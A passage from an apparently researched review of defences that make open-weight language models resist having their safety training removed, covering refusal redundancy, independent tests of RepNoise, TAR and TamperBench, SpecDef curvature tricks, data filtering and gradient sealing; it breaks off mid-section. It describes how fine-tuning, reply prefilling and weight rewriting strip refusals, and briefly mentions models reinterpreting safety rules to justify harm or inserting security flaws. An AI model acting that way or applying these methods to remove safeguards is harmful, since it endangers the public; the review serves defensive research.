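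Three of the four undefended models complied with at least 85% of harmful requests after losing less than 8% of their accuracy. Models with the redundant refusals lost about 19% before their compliance first passed 85%. The defended version of Llama 3 8B complied with only 78% after losing nearly 25%. These losses are larger than they look, because three of the six tests have only two possible answers and guessing would earn about 37.5% overall. A model that falls from 60% to about 49% loses 19% of its score but half of its margin over guessing.

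Redundancy alone could explain this apparent load-bearing safety. If refusal has ten copies, an attacker who deletes neurons has to delete many more of them, including some that the model also uses for other things. Losing those shared neurons would damage the model, but a more precise way of removing refusal might avoid that. The measure of compliance was also crude. It counted any reply that didn't open like a refusal, so some of the damaged models' replies that counted as compliance may have been nonsense.

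The refusals of one of these models can already be bypassed without changing its weights, and so without damaging the abilities stored in them. When Coalson and Hong began the model's reply with a few words of agreement, the defended Llama 3 8B fulfilled between 83.5% and 87.5% of harmful requests. Three of the other defended models fulfilled 5.5% or less. Coalson and Hong didn't test fine-tuning on harmful examples, which is the usual way to attack an open-weight model.

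A much simpler way to spread refusal out may be to vary its wording. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why a single direction so often controls refusal. Many of the refusals in training data open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". For the first token r of a refusal, the gradient with respect to the model's final activations is

g = Wp − w_r

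Here w_r is the vector the model's output layer associates with token r, and Wp is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each token. If every refusal begins with the same token, every example pushes the activations towards the same w_r, and refusal becomes concentrated in one direction.

Labunets measures the concentration by stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter in a set of vectors. For the opening tokens of the refusals in a dataset, it is

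stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

If all the refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If half of them do, it is 2, and if there are 16 equally common openings, it is 16. The model's activations were much more concentrated than expected from the most varied data, with stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in most measurements.

To test whether variety helps, Labunets fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different refusal openings from 1 to 16. Each training run stopped when the model refused about 60% of the time. The attack, which suppressed one refusal direction, removed fewer refusals from the models trained on more varied openings.

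This change is easy to make, but the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of attack. An attacker could suppress several directions. Labunets left this for others to study, noting that it would work only if it didn't degrade the model's performance. If the safeguards were tied to the model's abilities, suppressing them would degrade performance, but the experiments didn't measure whether it does. Labunets also thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

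### Understanding values and acting on them

Some people expect that as models take on harder work, their abilities will come to depend on their values without anyone designing it. A model that gives medical advice or manages a project often faces situations that no rule covers, and to handle them well it has to understand what the people involved value. If they are right, removing a model's values should also make it worse at its job.

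The first part of this argument has some support. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a spec: one with only five rules, one that added the reasons behind them, and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Adding reasons was better at preventing what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In one Qwen model, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with the reasons and to 12% with the extra rules.

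But understanding values is different from acting on them, and the argument doesn't justify the step from one to the other. A skilled fraudster understands what the victim cares about, and a model has to know its safety rules to twist them into an excuse for a harmful action. In the email tests, the documents alone worked far less well than documents and examples together, so learning what the spec said and why was not enough to make the models follow it. OLMo-3 likewise kept nearly all of its moral judgment when it lost its refusals.

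A supporter could reply that some work requires a model to act on values as well. An agent that runs a company's accounts unsupervised for a week must avoid deleting records or misleading the owner, even if nobody thought to forbid it. An agent indifferent to such things would be bad at the job. However, this is concern for the person the agent works for. A misuser would like to keep that and remove the agent's concern for everybody else.

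Dependence could still arise if a model's concern for strangers were hard to separate from its concern for its user, so that training it to harm strangers also made it careless or treacherous towards the user. There are signs that this can happen. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that malicious fine-tuning on a single task can lead to harmful behaviour on others, and tests for this effect include whether a model slips security flaws into code. But losing refusals doesn't generally have this effect, since most of the models that Young altered still followed instructions and wrote code about as well as the originals.

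## What independent tests found

Almost all the reported successes of these defences come from their inventors, who choose the attacks, settings and scoring for their tests. An attacker isn't bound by those choices. Since 2024, other researchers have repeated the inventors' tests or run their own, and have nearly always found the defences weaker than reported.

### Small changes to the same test

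Xiangyu Qi led the 2023 experiments that showed how cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two prominent claims to have solved that problem. Henderson, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had introduced the idea of self-destructing models.

One claim was about RepNoise, a defence that Domenic Rosati and others described in *Representation Noising* (2024). It trains a model so that its activations on harmful material resemble random noise, which should leave little for an attacker to recover through fine-tuning. The paper reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other claim was that TAR, which simulates attacks during training, could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to recover dangerous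 biological knowledge. Qi and colleagues tested the models that the inventors of each defence had released, mostly using attacks that the inventors had said the models could resist.

Independent testers first repeated some of the original attacks five times each, with the training examples in random order. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The testers also repeated three attacks on TAR. TAR's inventors had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on dangerous biology to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was above 60%.

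The inventors' figures fell within the range of the new results, so they were genuine. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best model. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. Five fine-tuning runs on this scale are a small expense for the attacker.

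When Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training program with a widely used one, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as ordinary Llama 2. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first steps of an attack unstable, which damaged the model. With settings that avoided this instability, attacks reliably recovered the dangerous knowledge.

The test format also affected the score. When the researchers checked only which answer letter the first TAR model rated most likely, it scored about 25% on dangerous biology, no better than guessing. When they put the same questions in the usual chat format and read the full answers, it scored over 45%, so it still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. Tamirisa and colleagues' retrained version didn't have this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as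 "What is microbiology?"

Fine-tuning on harmless material gave further evidence that the models still contained the dangerous knowledge. A hundred harmless examples were enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. The retrained TAR model recovered much of its dangerous knowledge after training on material that TAR's inventors had wanted it to retain. That material wasn't supposed to contain the dangerous knowledge, so the model must have kept most of it.

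Qi and colleagues also ran a wider range of tests on the retrained TAR model before any attack:

| Test | Original Llama 3 8B | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Coding | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 4.3% | 18.8% |

This model's MMLU score makes it look far more capable than it was, since it had lost nearly all its ability to solve school maths problems. It also complied more often with harmful requests in general, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of its earlier refusals.

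Qi and colleagues also criticised how Tamirisa and colleagues averaged their results. Of the 28 attacks in the original biology test, 20 used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which got past TAR. In an invented example, if 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%. That would look like success, even though an attacker could reach 65% by using either of the two stronger attacks. Qi and colleagues want developers to emphasise the worst case and say exactly which attacks a defence covers. They cite safe ratings as an example, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

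### What the inventors say

Tamirisa and colleagues reduced their claim to 500 steps of consistent protection in response. The RepNoise paper acknowledges in an appendix that its method is "very sensitive" to its settings. At one learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) but failed after one pass with another. The paper calls this sensitivity a limitation and gives it as the reason for not reporting averages over several seeds.

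RepNoise's results still varied widely between seeds when Nguyen and colleagues, who have developed a competing method of immunization, tested it in November 2026. With three seeds, its harmfulness scores after one attack were 15.7, 36.9 and 44.4, while their own method's scores ranged only from 24.6 to 27.5. They have an obvious interest in this comparison, but their main results used the seed most favourable to RepNoise, and with that seed alone RepNoise would have looked better.

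Critics and inventors of these defences agree on some points. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences may make attacks harder for some attackers, and say that protecting models from accidental damage would be useful progress. In 2026 Rosati and others wrote that existing methods of resisting training, which include his own earlier method, "fail under systematic evaluation".

### Tampering as a stress test

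Testers usually look for dangerous behaviour by trying different prompts, but they can't try every prompt, so they may miss the model's worst answer. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) put models under greater stress by tampering with them, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect.

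Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods, including RepNoise and TAR, to suppress dangerous biological knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions from each method and added a TAR model that its inventors had released, making 65 models. They attacked each one with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. When AISI contributed an unpublished prompt attack, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 models. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, even for a model whose weights are never released.

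To compare the methods, the researchers calculated an unlearning score:

score = (dangerous knowledge lost − general ability lost) / (dangerous knowledge above guessing in the original model)

A perfect method would score 1, and a method that changed nothing would score 0. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on conversation. The original model's accuracy on dangerous biology was 0.70, which is 0.45 above guessing. Representation rerouting, a method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, lowered this accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by only 0.01, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered accuracy on dangerous biology nearly as much, by 0.42, but it also lowered general ability by 0.38, so it scored only 0.09.

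These scores describe the models before tampering. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps, with no more than 128 examples, undid every method except TAR. A single step raised accuracy on dangerous biology by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight. After the most effective tampering, the TAR model scored 36%, while the others scored between 57% and 71%. Che and colleagues still call TAR's resistance "unremarkable" because the model struggled to write fluently even before tampering. Its conversation score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original. Qi and colleagues measured a much smaller loss on a similar test of a released TAR model, from 6.8 to 5.3 out of 10, so the damage may depend on the training or the test.

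Che and colleagues weren't fully independent, because the team included inventors of RepNoise and of two other methods in the comparison. They don't seem to have favoured their own work, since the highest score went to representation rerouting, which other researchers had developed.

### One standard for 21 models

These studies used different models, attacks and measures, so it was still hard to tell which defences worked best. Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 to provide a common standard, and presented it at the KDD conference that August. Their main experiment tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences.

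Six of the nine kinds of tampering are harmful fine-tuning, two are harmless fine-tuning, and one is an attack that changes the model's internal representations without training its weights. In each set of 40 trials, a program used earlier results to choose promising new settings. The attack without training took so much computing that the researchers tried it with only one combination.

A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean the model fulfilled 74% of requests.

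When attacks were limited to a 10% loss on MMLU-Pro, all 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Each of the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so attackers had several effective options. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful with little loss of ability, though the effect was smaller. In a smaller experiment, one kind of harmful fine-tuning brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

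### Why the capability limit matters

Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B that the program found after one kind of fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Guessing earns about 10%, so this version had lost over four-fifths of its score above guessing and was probably of little use to a criminal.

The limit also makes TamperBench a fairly direct test of load-bearing safety, because the program searches for a harmful model that has kept at least 90% of its score, which would be a counterexample. If a self-destructing model worked as intended, the search would find only safe models and broken ones. If the researchers had ignored ability, they might have counted some of the broken models as successful attacks and concluded that the defence had failed.

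The test has two weaknesses. The program searched only for harmfulness and the researchers applied the limit afterwards, so a search that also tried to preserve ability might find models that are both more harmful and more capable. The limit is also relative to the attacked model's starting score. A model that starts at 45% can lose 4.5 points, but one that a defence has already reduced to 18% can lose only 1.8. An attack on the weaker model can therefore count as successful even though the result is far less capable than an ordinary model.

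### Defended models

Of the five released models with defences, TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with undefended Llama 3 8B. After harmful tampering, it still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before tampering, TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of the gap arose because TAR often failed to give its answer as a letter. A more forgiving grader raised its score to 24%, which is still a large loss.

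The other four defences barely helped against harmful attacks. One of them, CRL, made harmless fine-tuning less damaging, but the worst-case score under harmful tampering was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it. Some of the TamperBench researchers had helped invent CRL, and one had helped invent another of the five methods, so they were reporting failures of their own work.

In a separate experiment, the team wrote its own versions of seven defences and applied each to three models, making 21 more defended models. One defence, SDD, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model's general ability. After harmful attacks, the average harmfulness of the SDD-defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B was within 0.04 of that of their undefended counterparts. The limit on lost ability applied here too, so the attacked models were about as harmful as they would have been without SDD,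 and they still worked.

In Chen and colleagues' own test, by contrast, a protected Llama 2 model lost much of its ability under harmful fine-tuning. Both results can be right, because one attack may wreck a model while another leaves it working. TamperBench's result matters more for a claim of load-bearing safety, because TamperBench is used to search for attacks that leave the model working.

Supporters of SDD could fairly object that Hossain and colleagues didn't test Chen and colleagues' own models. They applied the original paper's settings to newer base models, which might need different ones. Reproducing a defence can also go wrong. Their version of another method, CTRL, lowered one Llama model's MMLU-Pro score to about 8%, but ordinary training on the same data did similar damage, so the fault wasn't in CTRL's central idea. They also tested both their own version of RSN-Tune and the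 original program, and found no evidence that either helped.

Better settings did help against weaker attacks. The team adjusted two of the defences to resist an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After this attack, Qwen3-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.07 with the adjusted version of one defence, Booster, compared with 0.56 with Booster's original settings. Under full-strength fine-tuning, neither defence brought any model's score below 0.82. These results support using such methods against accidents or small amounts of bad data, but not against someone who sets out to remove the safeguards.

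### How many steps it takes

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a paper mainly about the mathematics of slowing attackers down, compared ten earlier defences by how quickly fine-tuning defeats them. They counted the steps a model needed to score over 60% on a test of dangerous biology, stopping at about 510, and averaged the results over three seeds. These are the results for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B model and four of the defences:

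| Model | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU (unlearning) | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Data filtering | not given | not given | over 510 | 126 |

Attackers choose the learning rate, so the smallest number of steps in each row is the one that matters. It is 10 for the undefended model, 30 for RepNoise and 66 for TAR. TAR's result is a real improvement, but it only makes a very short training run slightly longer. TAR did much better at the lowest learning rate, where its accuracy was still only 31% after 510 steps.

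The 66 steps are also far fewer than the 500 for which Tamirisa and colleagues claim consistent protection. Rosati and colleagues applied TAR to a newer Llama model, so the original claim could still be right, but the difference suggests that results for one model and one set of attacks may not carry over to others.

Data filtering did best, but the filtered model had a different base from the others, so its result isn't directly comparable with theirs. Rosati and colleagues also counted a run as finished if the model broke down, meaning that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubled. They reported no such breakdown for any of the ten earlier defences, so by this rough measure the attacks recovered the dangerous knowledge without causing a collapse. The paper also proposes a rival method, so Rosati and colleagues had a reason to show that earlier ones fail, though one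 of those, RepNoise, was Rosati's own.

*Open Technical Problems* describes the same gap across the field. Developers often report that a defence resists thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in independent tests the best defences last only several hundred steps. One co-author, Dan Hendrycks, helped develop TAR, so this criticism comes partly from someone who builds such defences.

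Part of the gap arises because some results count training examples and others count training steps. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps, so a claim of resistance to 10,000 examples can agree with a test that finds resistance to a few hundred steps. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the first version of TAR was claimed to resist 5,000 steps. Readers need to know which unit a claim uses and how many examples are in each step.

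### Self-destructing methods

Most of this evidence is about defences whose inventors never claimed that breaking them would make the model collapse. The failures show that tamper resistance is hard to achieve, but they are weaker evidence about whether developers can make safety load-bearing.

Outsiders have tested at least two methods that do aim for collapse, SDD and SEAM. The TamperBench experiment included SDD. Feng and colleagues, who were promoting their own defence, found that SEAM mostly failed against harmful reinforcement learning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that SEAM and TAR are weaker against methods that involve no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and argues that resisting harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper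 resistance.

No one independent of the inventors appears to have published a test of Henderson and colleagues' original method for blocking a single task, Yi and colleagues' CTRAP, or Feng and colleagues' Token Buncher, though such a test may exist. These methods may be better than the ones outsiders have tested, but the inventors' own results are weak evidence of that, because small changes to a test have often overturned similar claims.

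## What mathematics says about lasting resistance

Independent testers have often beaten a defence with attacks only slightly different from those its inventors tried. A proof could cover every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet. Some researchers have sought such a guarantee by making a released model so slow to retrain that attackers give up, and others by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that attackers have to teach it from scratch. Mathematical results from 2026 set limits on both approaches, but they establish less about models designed to collapse when their safeguards are removed.

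### Why steepness limits the speed of training

Take a model with a single weight w and a loss of ½cw². The gradient is cw, so one training step gives

w_new = (1 − ηc) · w

The curvature c measures how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. If the learning rate η times c is between 0 and 2, the weight shrinks towards zero, its best value. Above 2, every step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. With a curvature of 10,000, the learning rate must therefore stay below 0.0002 for training to converge.

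That slows training only if the model also has flatter directions, because the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. A learning rate of 0.0001 would take this weight to zero in one step, but a second weight with a curvature of 1 would shrink by only 0.01% per step and need about 6,900 steps to halve.

Rosati and colleagues turned this speed limit into a defence in February 2026, in the same paper that compared how quickly fine-tuning defeats ten earlier methods. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only gradients needs roughly

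steps ≈ distance × √(2L / ε)

where L is at least as large as the highest curvature, the distance is how far the weights have to travel, and ε is how close the loss must get to its minimum. Multiplying L by 100 multiplies the steps by 10. The formula describes the hardest loss with a given L, so a particular model may train faster.

Instead of raising the curvature, a developer could try to trap the attacker's training in a bad local minimum. But such traps are rare in large networks, finding one takes too much computation, and random noise can move a training run out of it. A developer could also try to move the weights further from where the attacker wants them. But pre-trained weights are already close to good settings for most tasks, and methods for increasing the distance haven't worked.

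Rounding can add to the protection from high curvature. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a small enough update is lost, and many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about 0.000001. If high curvature makes training diverge at every larger rate, the attacker has no usable rate. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, measured the rounding effect in a model from which they had removed the ability to program in Perl. When they retrained it on eight examples at a rate of 0.000001, rounding the weights to the 16-bit format usually used for release erased 82% of the recovered skill. At rates at least ten times higher, almost all of the recovered skill survived, so rounding is a defence only if something else forces the attacker to use the lower rate.

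### Changing the weights but not the answers

A developer who raises the curvature also has to keep the model's answers the same. They can do both through reparameterisation, which means rewriting a model's weights so that it computes the same outputs but responds differently to training.

For example, a model might multiply its input by two weights, a and b. For an input of 1, the output is 1 both in an ordinary version where each weight is 1 and in a rewritten version where a is 10,000 and b is 0.0001. Suppose each version then takes one training step towards an output of 2, with a loss of ½(ab − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.01. In the ordinary version, both gradients are −1, so each weight rises to 1.01 and the output to about 1.02. In the rewritten version, the gradient for b is −10,000, so b jumps to about 100 and the output to about a million.

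SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, does this to a full-sized model. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, which stretches the list more in some directions than in others. SpecDef multiplies the largest stretch factors in a few layers by a chosen number α, then adds compensating layers that shrink the same directions by the same amount. Rosati and colleagues prove that the model's highest curvature is at least as large as a layer's biggest stretch factor times several terms from the surrounding layers. Some of those terms measure how well the layers' directions line up. If the directions line up badly, the bound is weak and the developer may have to alter more layers.

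Rewriting ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss took under 15 seconds. In tests of ordinary ability, the method changed benchmark scores by at most 1 point, even with an α of a billion. With an α of 10,000, every attempt to reteach dangerous biology to Llama 3.1 8B at any of five learning rates broke the model within about 20 steps. Fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests was harder to stop, and only an α of a million broke the model in every run. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without making training diverge.

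This looks much like a self-destructing model, and Rosati and colleagues, like Henderson and colleagues, count a collapsed model as a success for the defence. But SpecDef obstructs training on any data, so it fails the control that separates load-bearing safety from fragility. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest linking the curvature to particular kinds of data, an idea some of them pursued in a July 2026 paper.

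### What it costs to get the speed back

The same February paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Let n be the number of layers and M the largest stretch factor in any of them. By adding at most (k − 1) · n further layers, the attacker can spread the stretching out until the largest factor is only

M^(1/k)

The model then has roughly k times as many layers. If M is a million, doubling the layers brings it down to 1,000, tripling them brings it to 100, and multiplying them by six brings it to 10. The attacker's work is linear in the size of the model and grows only with the number of digits in M, so a developer has to square M to double that work.

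In a test on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer rewritten, the attacker needed about 4 times as many parameters to overcome an α of 100,000 and about 10 times as many for an α of 10 million. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which a good gaming computer could handle. Larger models would need more memory and time, as they would for anything else an attacker did with them.

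Another theorem extends the problem to defences other than SpecDef. It assumes that the model's inputs are limited in size and that its activation functions (the simple curves it applies between layers) and their first two derivatives are suitably bounded. Under those conditions, rewriting the weight tables is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same. Any defence that raises the curvature this way is open to the same countermeasure.

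Rosati and colleagues say this applies to every method that tries to maximise training time for unsafe goals. That wider claim depends partly on their argument against local minima and distance, which is persuasive but isn't a theorem. Their formula also gives only an upper limit on the training time an attacker needs, so it doesn't rule out a faster attack. They admit that someone who recognises SpecDef's compensating layers could reverse the rewriting more directly.

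The analysis leaves out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch and those who distil the model by training another to copy its outputs. For everyone else, the researchers distinguish a safety regime, where nobody is trying to remove the safeguards, from a security regime, where somebody is. They recommend slowing training only in the safety regime, for instance to prevent accidental loss of refusals. Even there, SpecDef has a drawback, because a company whose harmless fine-tuning would have eroded the refusals now gets a broken model. Against determined attackers, the researchers prefer encryption and hardware that checks what it is running.

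### Leaving the knowledge out

Slowing down training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it at all. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

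The researchers used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strong filter discarded all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and discarded only about 5% of that stage's data. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

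All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some harmless text more than once. The researchers found no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge (excluding biology). The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the dangerous biology test that didn't let them compare the possible answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. According to the paper, the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid the safeguards in the comparison models.

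The filtered model does not always last 10,000 steps. In the February relearning test, it lasted only 126 steps at the highest learning rate, although the settings and scoring were different. O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" because somebody who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be a bigger obstacle. The research datasets they relied on cost over $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

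A safeguard added after training helped stop the filtered models from using dangerous information in a prompt, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. Training the models on documents with deliberate biology errors didn't help either. Their scores on the real test often went up, perhaps because the documents made them better at guessing answers to biology questions.

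Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that the models Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content weren't consistently harder to fine-tune towards harm. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small, removable set of documents, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or compliant. If so, filtering can't make refusals themselves more durable.

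*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to improve on filtering by adding active suppression. It alternates between training models on filtered text and adjusting their weights to make them worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to know, though this trade-off improved with model size.

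### A separate goal from alignment

Results like these have encouraged some researchers to treat dangerous knowledge as a separate problem. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment. They define alignment as following human intentions and values, which depends on context. A question about a virus may be fine from a student but alarming from someone else, so attackers pretend to be students. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, such as never giving detailed instructions for making a pathogen deadlier.

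They distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, which leaves it in the model for someone to recover. Refusal training only suppresses capabilities. For open-weight models, they consider control over the training data the most robust defence, citing *Deep Ignorance*. They also conjecture that most of the alignment tax comes from capability control, since refusing harmless requests is a side effect of safeguards and not of following instructions. They did not measure this, and they admit that developers' usual training makes the two hard to tell apart.

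One objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove cleanly. One reply is that making the knowledge harder to recover is still useful against most attackers. Strong interconnection would hinder capability control but, at least in principle, help load-bearing safety.

### Missing knowledge can still be quick to learn

In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind SpecDef, used reparameterisation to challenge the evidence for filtering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, along with a rewritten copy of each, on questions from the dangerous biology test. The rewriting scaled some weights up and others down by the same factor, so each copy gave the same answers as its original until training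 began.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% in training (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model learned its training questions just as well as the unfiltered one did. Rewriting also made the unfiltered model, which had seen all the dangerous text, slower to retrain than the filtered one. The paper concludes that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but elsewhere limits the finding to these runs and this amount of training.

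The evidence supports only a cautious conclusion. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, rewriting reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 points to 6 but didn't remove it. With only 100 of these questions, chance could easily move a score by 5 points in either direction. The researchers ran each condition with three random seeds, using plain gradient descent at one learning rate. Each run lasted 293 updates, while the original experiment lasted up to 10,000 steps. Most people fine-tune with methods that adjust the step size for each weight, and rewriting may affect those differently.

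The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but didn't try to speed up the unfiltered one. By the paper's reasoning, each model should be judged by its fastest version, and a faster unfiltered model might have pulled ahead again.

Some of the improvement may also come from the models learning how the questions are written. O'Brien and colleagues had found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on the full test, and they removed questions whose answers models could guess without reading the question. The October experiment drew on a pool of 1,273 questions, larger than either of their filtered sets. O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a response.

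The proof in the October paper is sounder than the experiment. It concerns mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another, which is zero when the two are independent. If a developer leaves a set of dangerous documents out of training, the weights contain no information about that particular set, so the mutual information between them is zero. This does not guarantee that relearning would be slow.

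Consider a model that receives an input X of either 1 or −1 and should answer with the same number. Its output is aX, and it starts with a = 0. It answers 0 every time, so its answers carry no information about the right ones. For any training example, the loss is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the gradient is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 takes a to 1, where the model is perfect. A model can therefore contain no information about a task and still learn it in a single step. A guarantee based only on mutual information would have to cover this model too, so it can never establish that learning the task takes more than one step.

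The result reverses if the example's output is changed to abX and both weights start at zero, because every gradient is then zero and gradient descent never changes them. If the weights start at a = 0 and b = 1, the model still learns the task in one step. Both versions have the same outputs and lack the same information, so the difference in learning must come from how the weights respond to training.

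The example is deliberately simple, and a real model can't learn virology in one step. The proof shows that a developer who wants a guarantee has to prove something about training as well as about what the model knows. It doesn't show that filtered models recover quickly or that filtering is useless, and Rosati and colleagues say filtering may still help. The need to prove something about training also applies to Glarou and Jaggi's method, whose main result is a count of training tokens, and that count might change if an attacker rewrote the weights.

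### Removing or sealing off a capability afterwards

Filtering has to happen before training, but developers often discover a dangerous capability only when they test the finished model. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, asked whether existing methods could remove a capability at that stage, withstand fine-tuning and abliteration, and leave related skills intact. They tried removing harmless stand-ins, such as geography, film directors and Perl, from models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method met all their requirements.

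Some models stopped giving answers but kept the underlying knowledge. Two versions of Qwen3-8B refused all 159 questions about places, but when given a list of candidates that included the right answer, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the unaltered model. These figures overstate how much an attacker would gain, because a much smaller model supplied the candidates, and its own top answers were right about as often overall as the altered models' picks.

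Removing a programming skill was hard to control. When Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers of the model, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, and similar runs often damaged its Bash skill before they reached the target for Perl. Editing one layer removed the skill more gradually and kept the neighbouring skills within the set limits. But all five models edited in one layer recovered at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples.

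These results fit the mathematics, since a low score at release is a poor guide to how fast a model can relearn. In future work, Proud and Fram plan to try load-bearing safety by binding refusal into the computations that a task depends on, so that removing the refusal would degrade the capability.

Gradient sealing is a more direct attempt to control relearning. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and note which of its gates open wider. They then train the original model to keep those gates nearly shut whenever the subject comes up. A gate's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by the slope of its activation function. In these models, that slope is 0.5 at an input of 0 but only about −0.0004 at −10, so a tightly shut gate passes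 on roughly a thousandth as much of the gradient as a gate at 0.

They prove a bound for one small training step:

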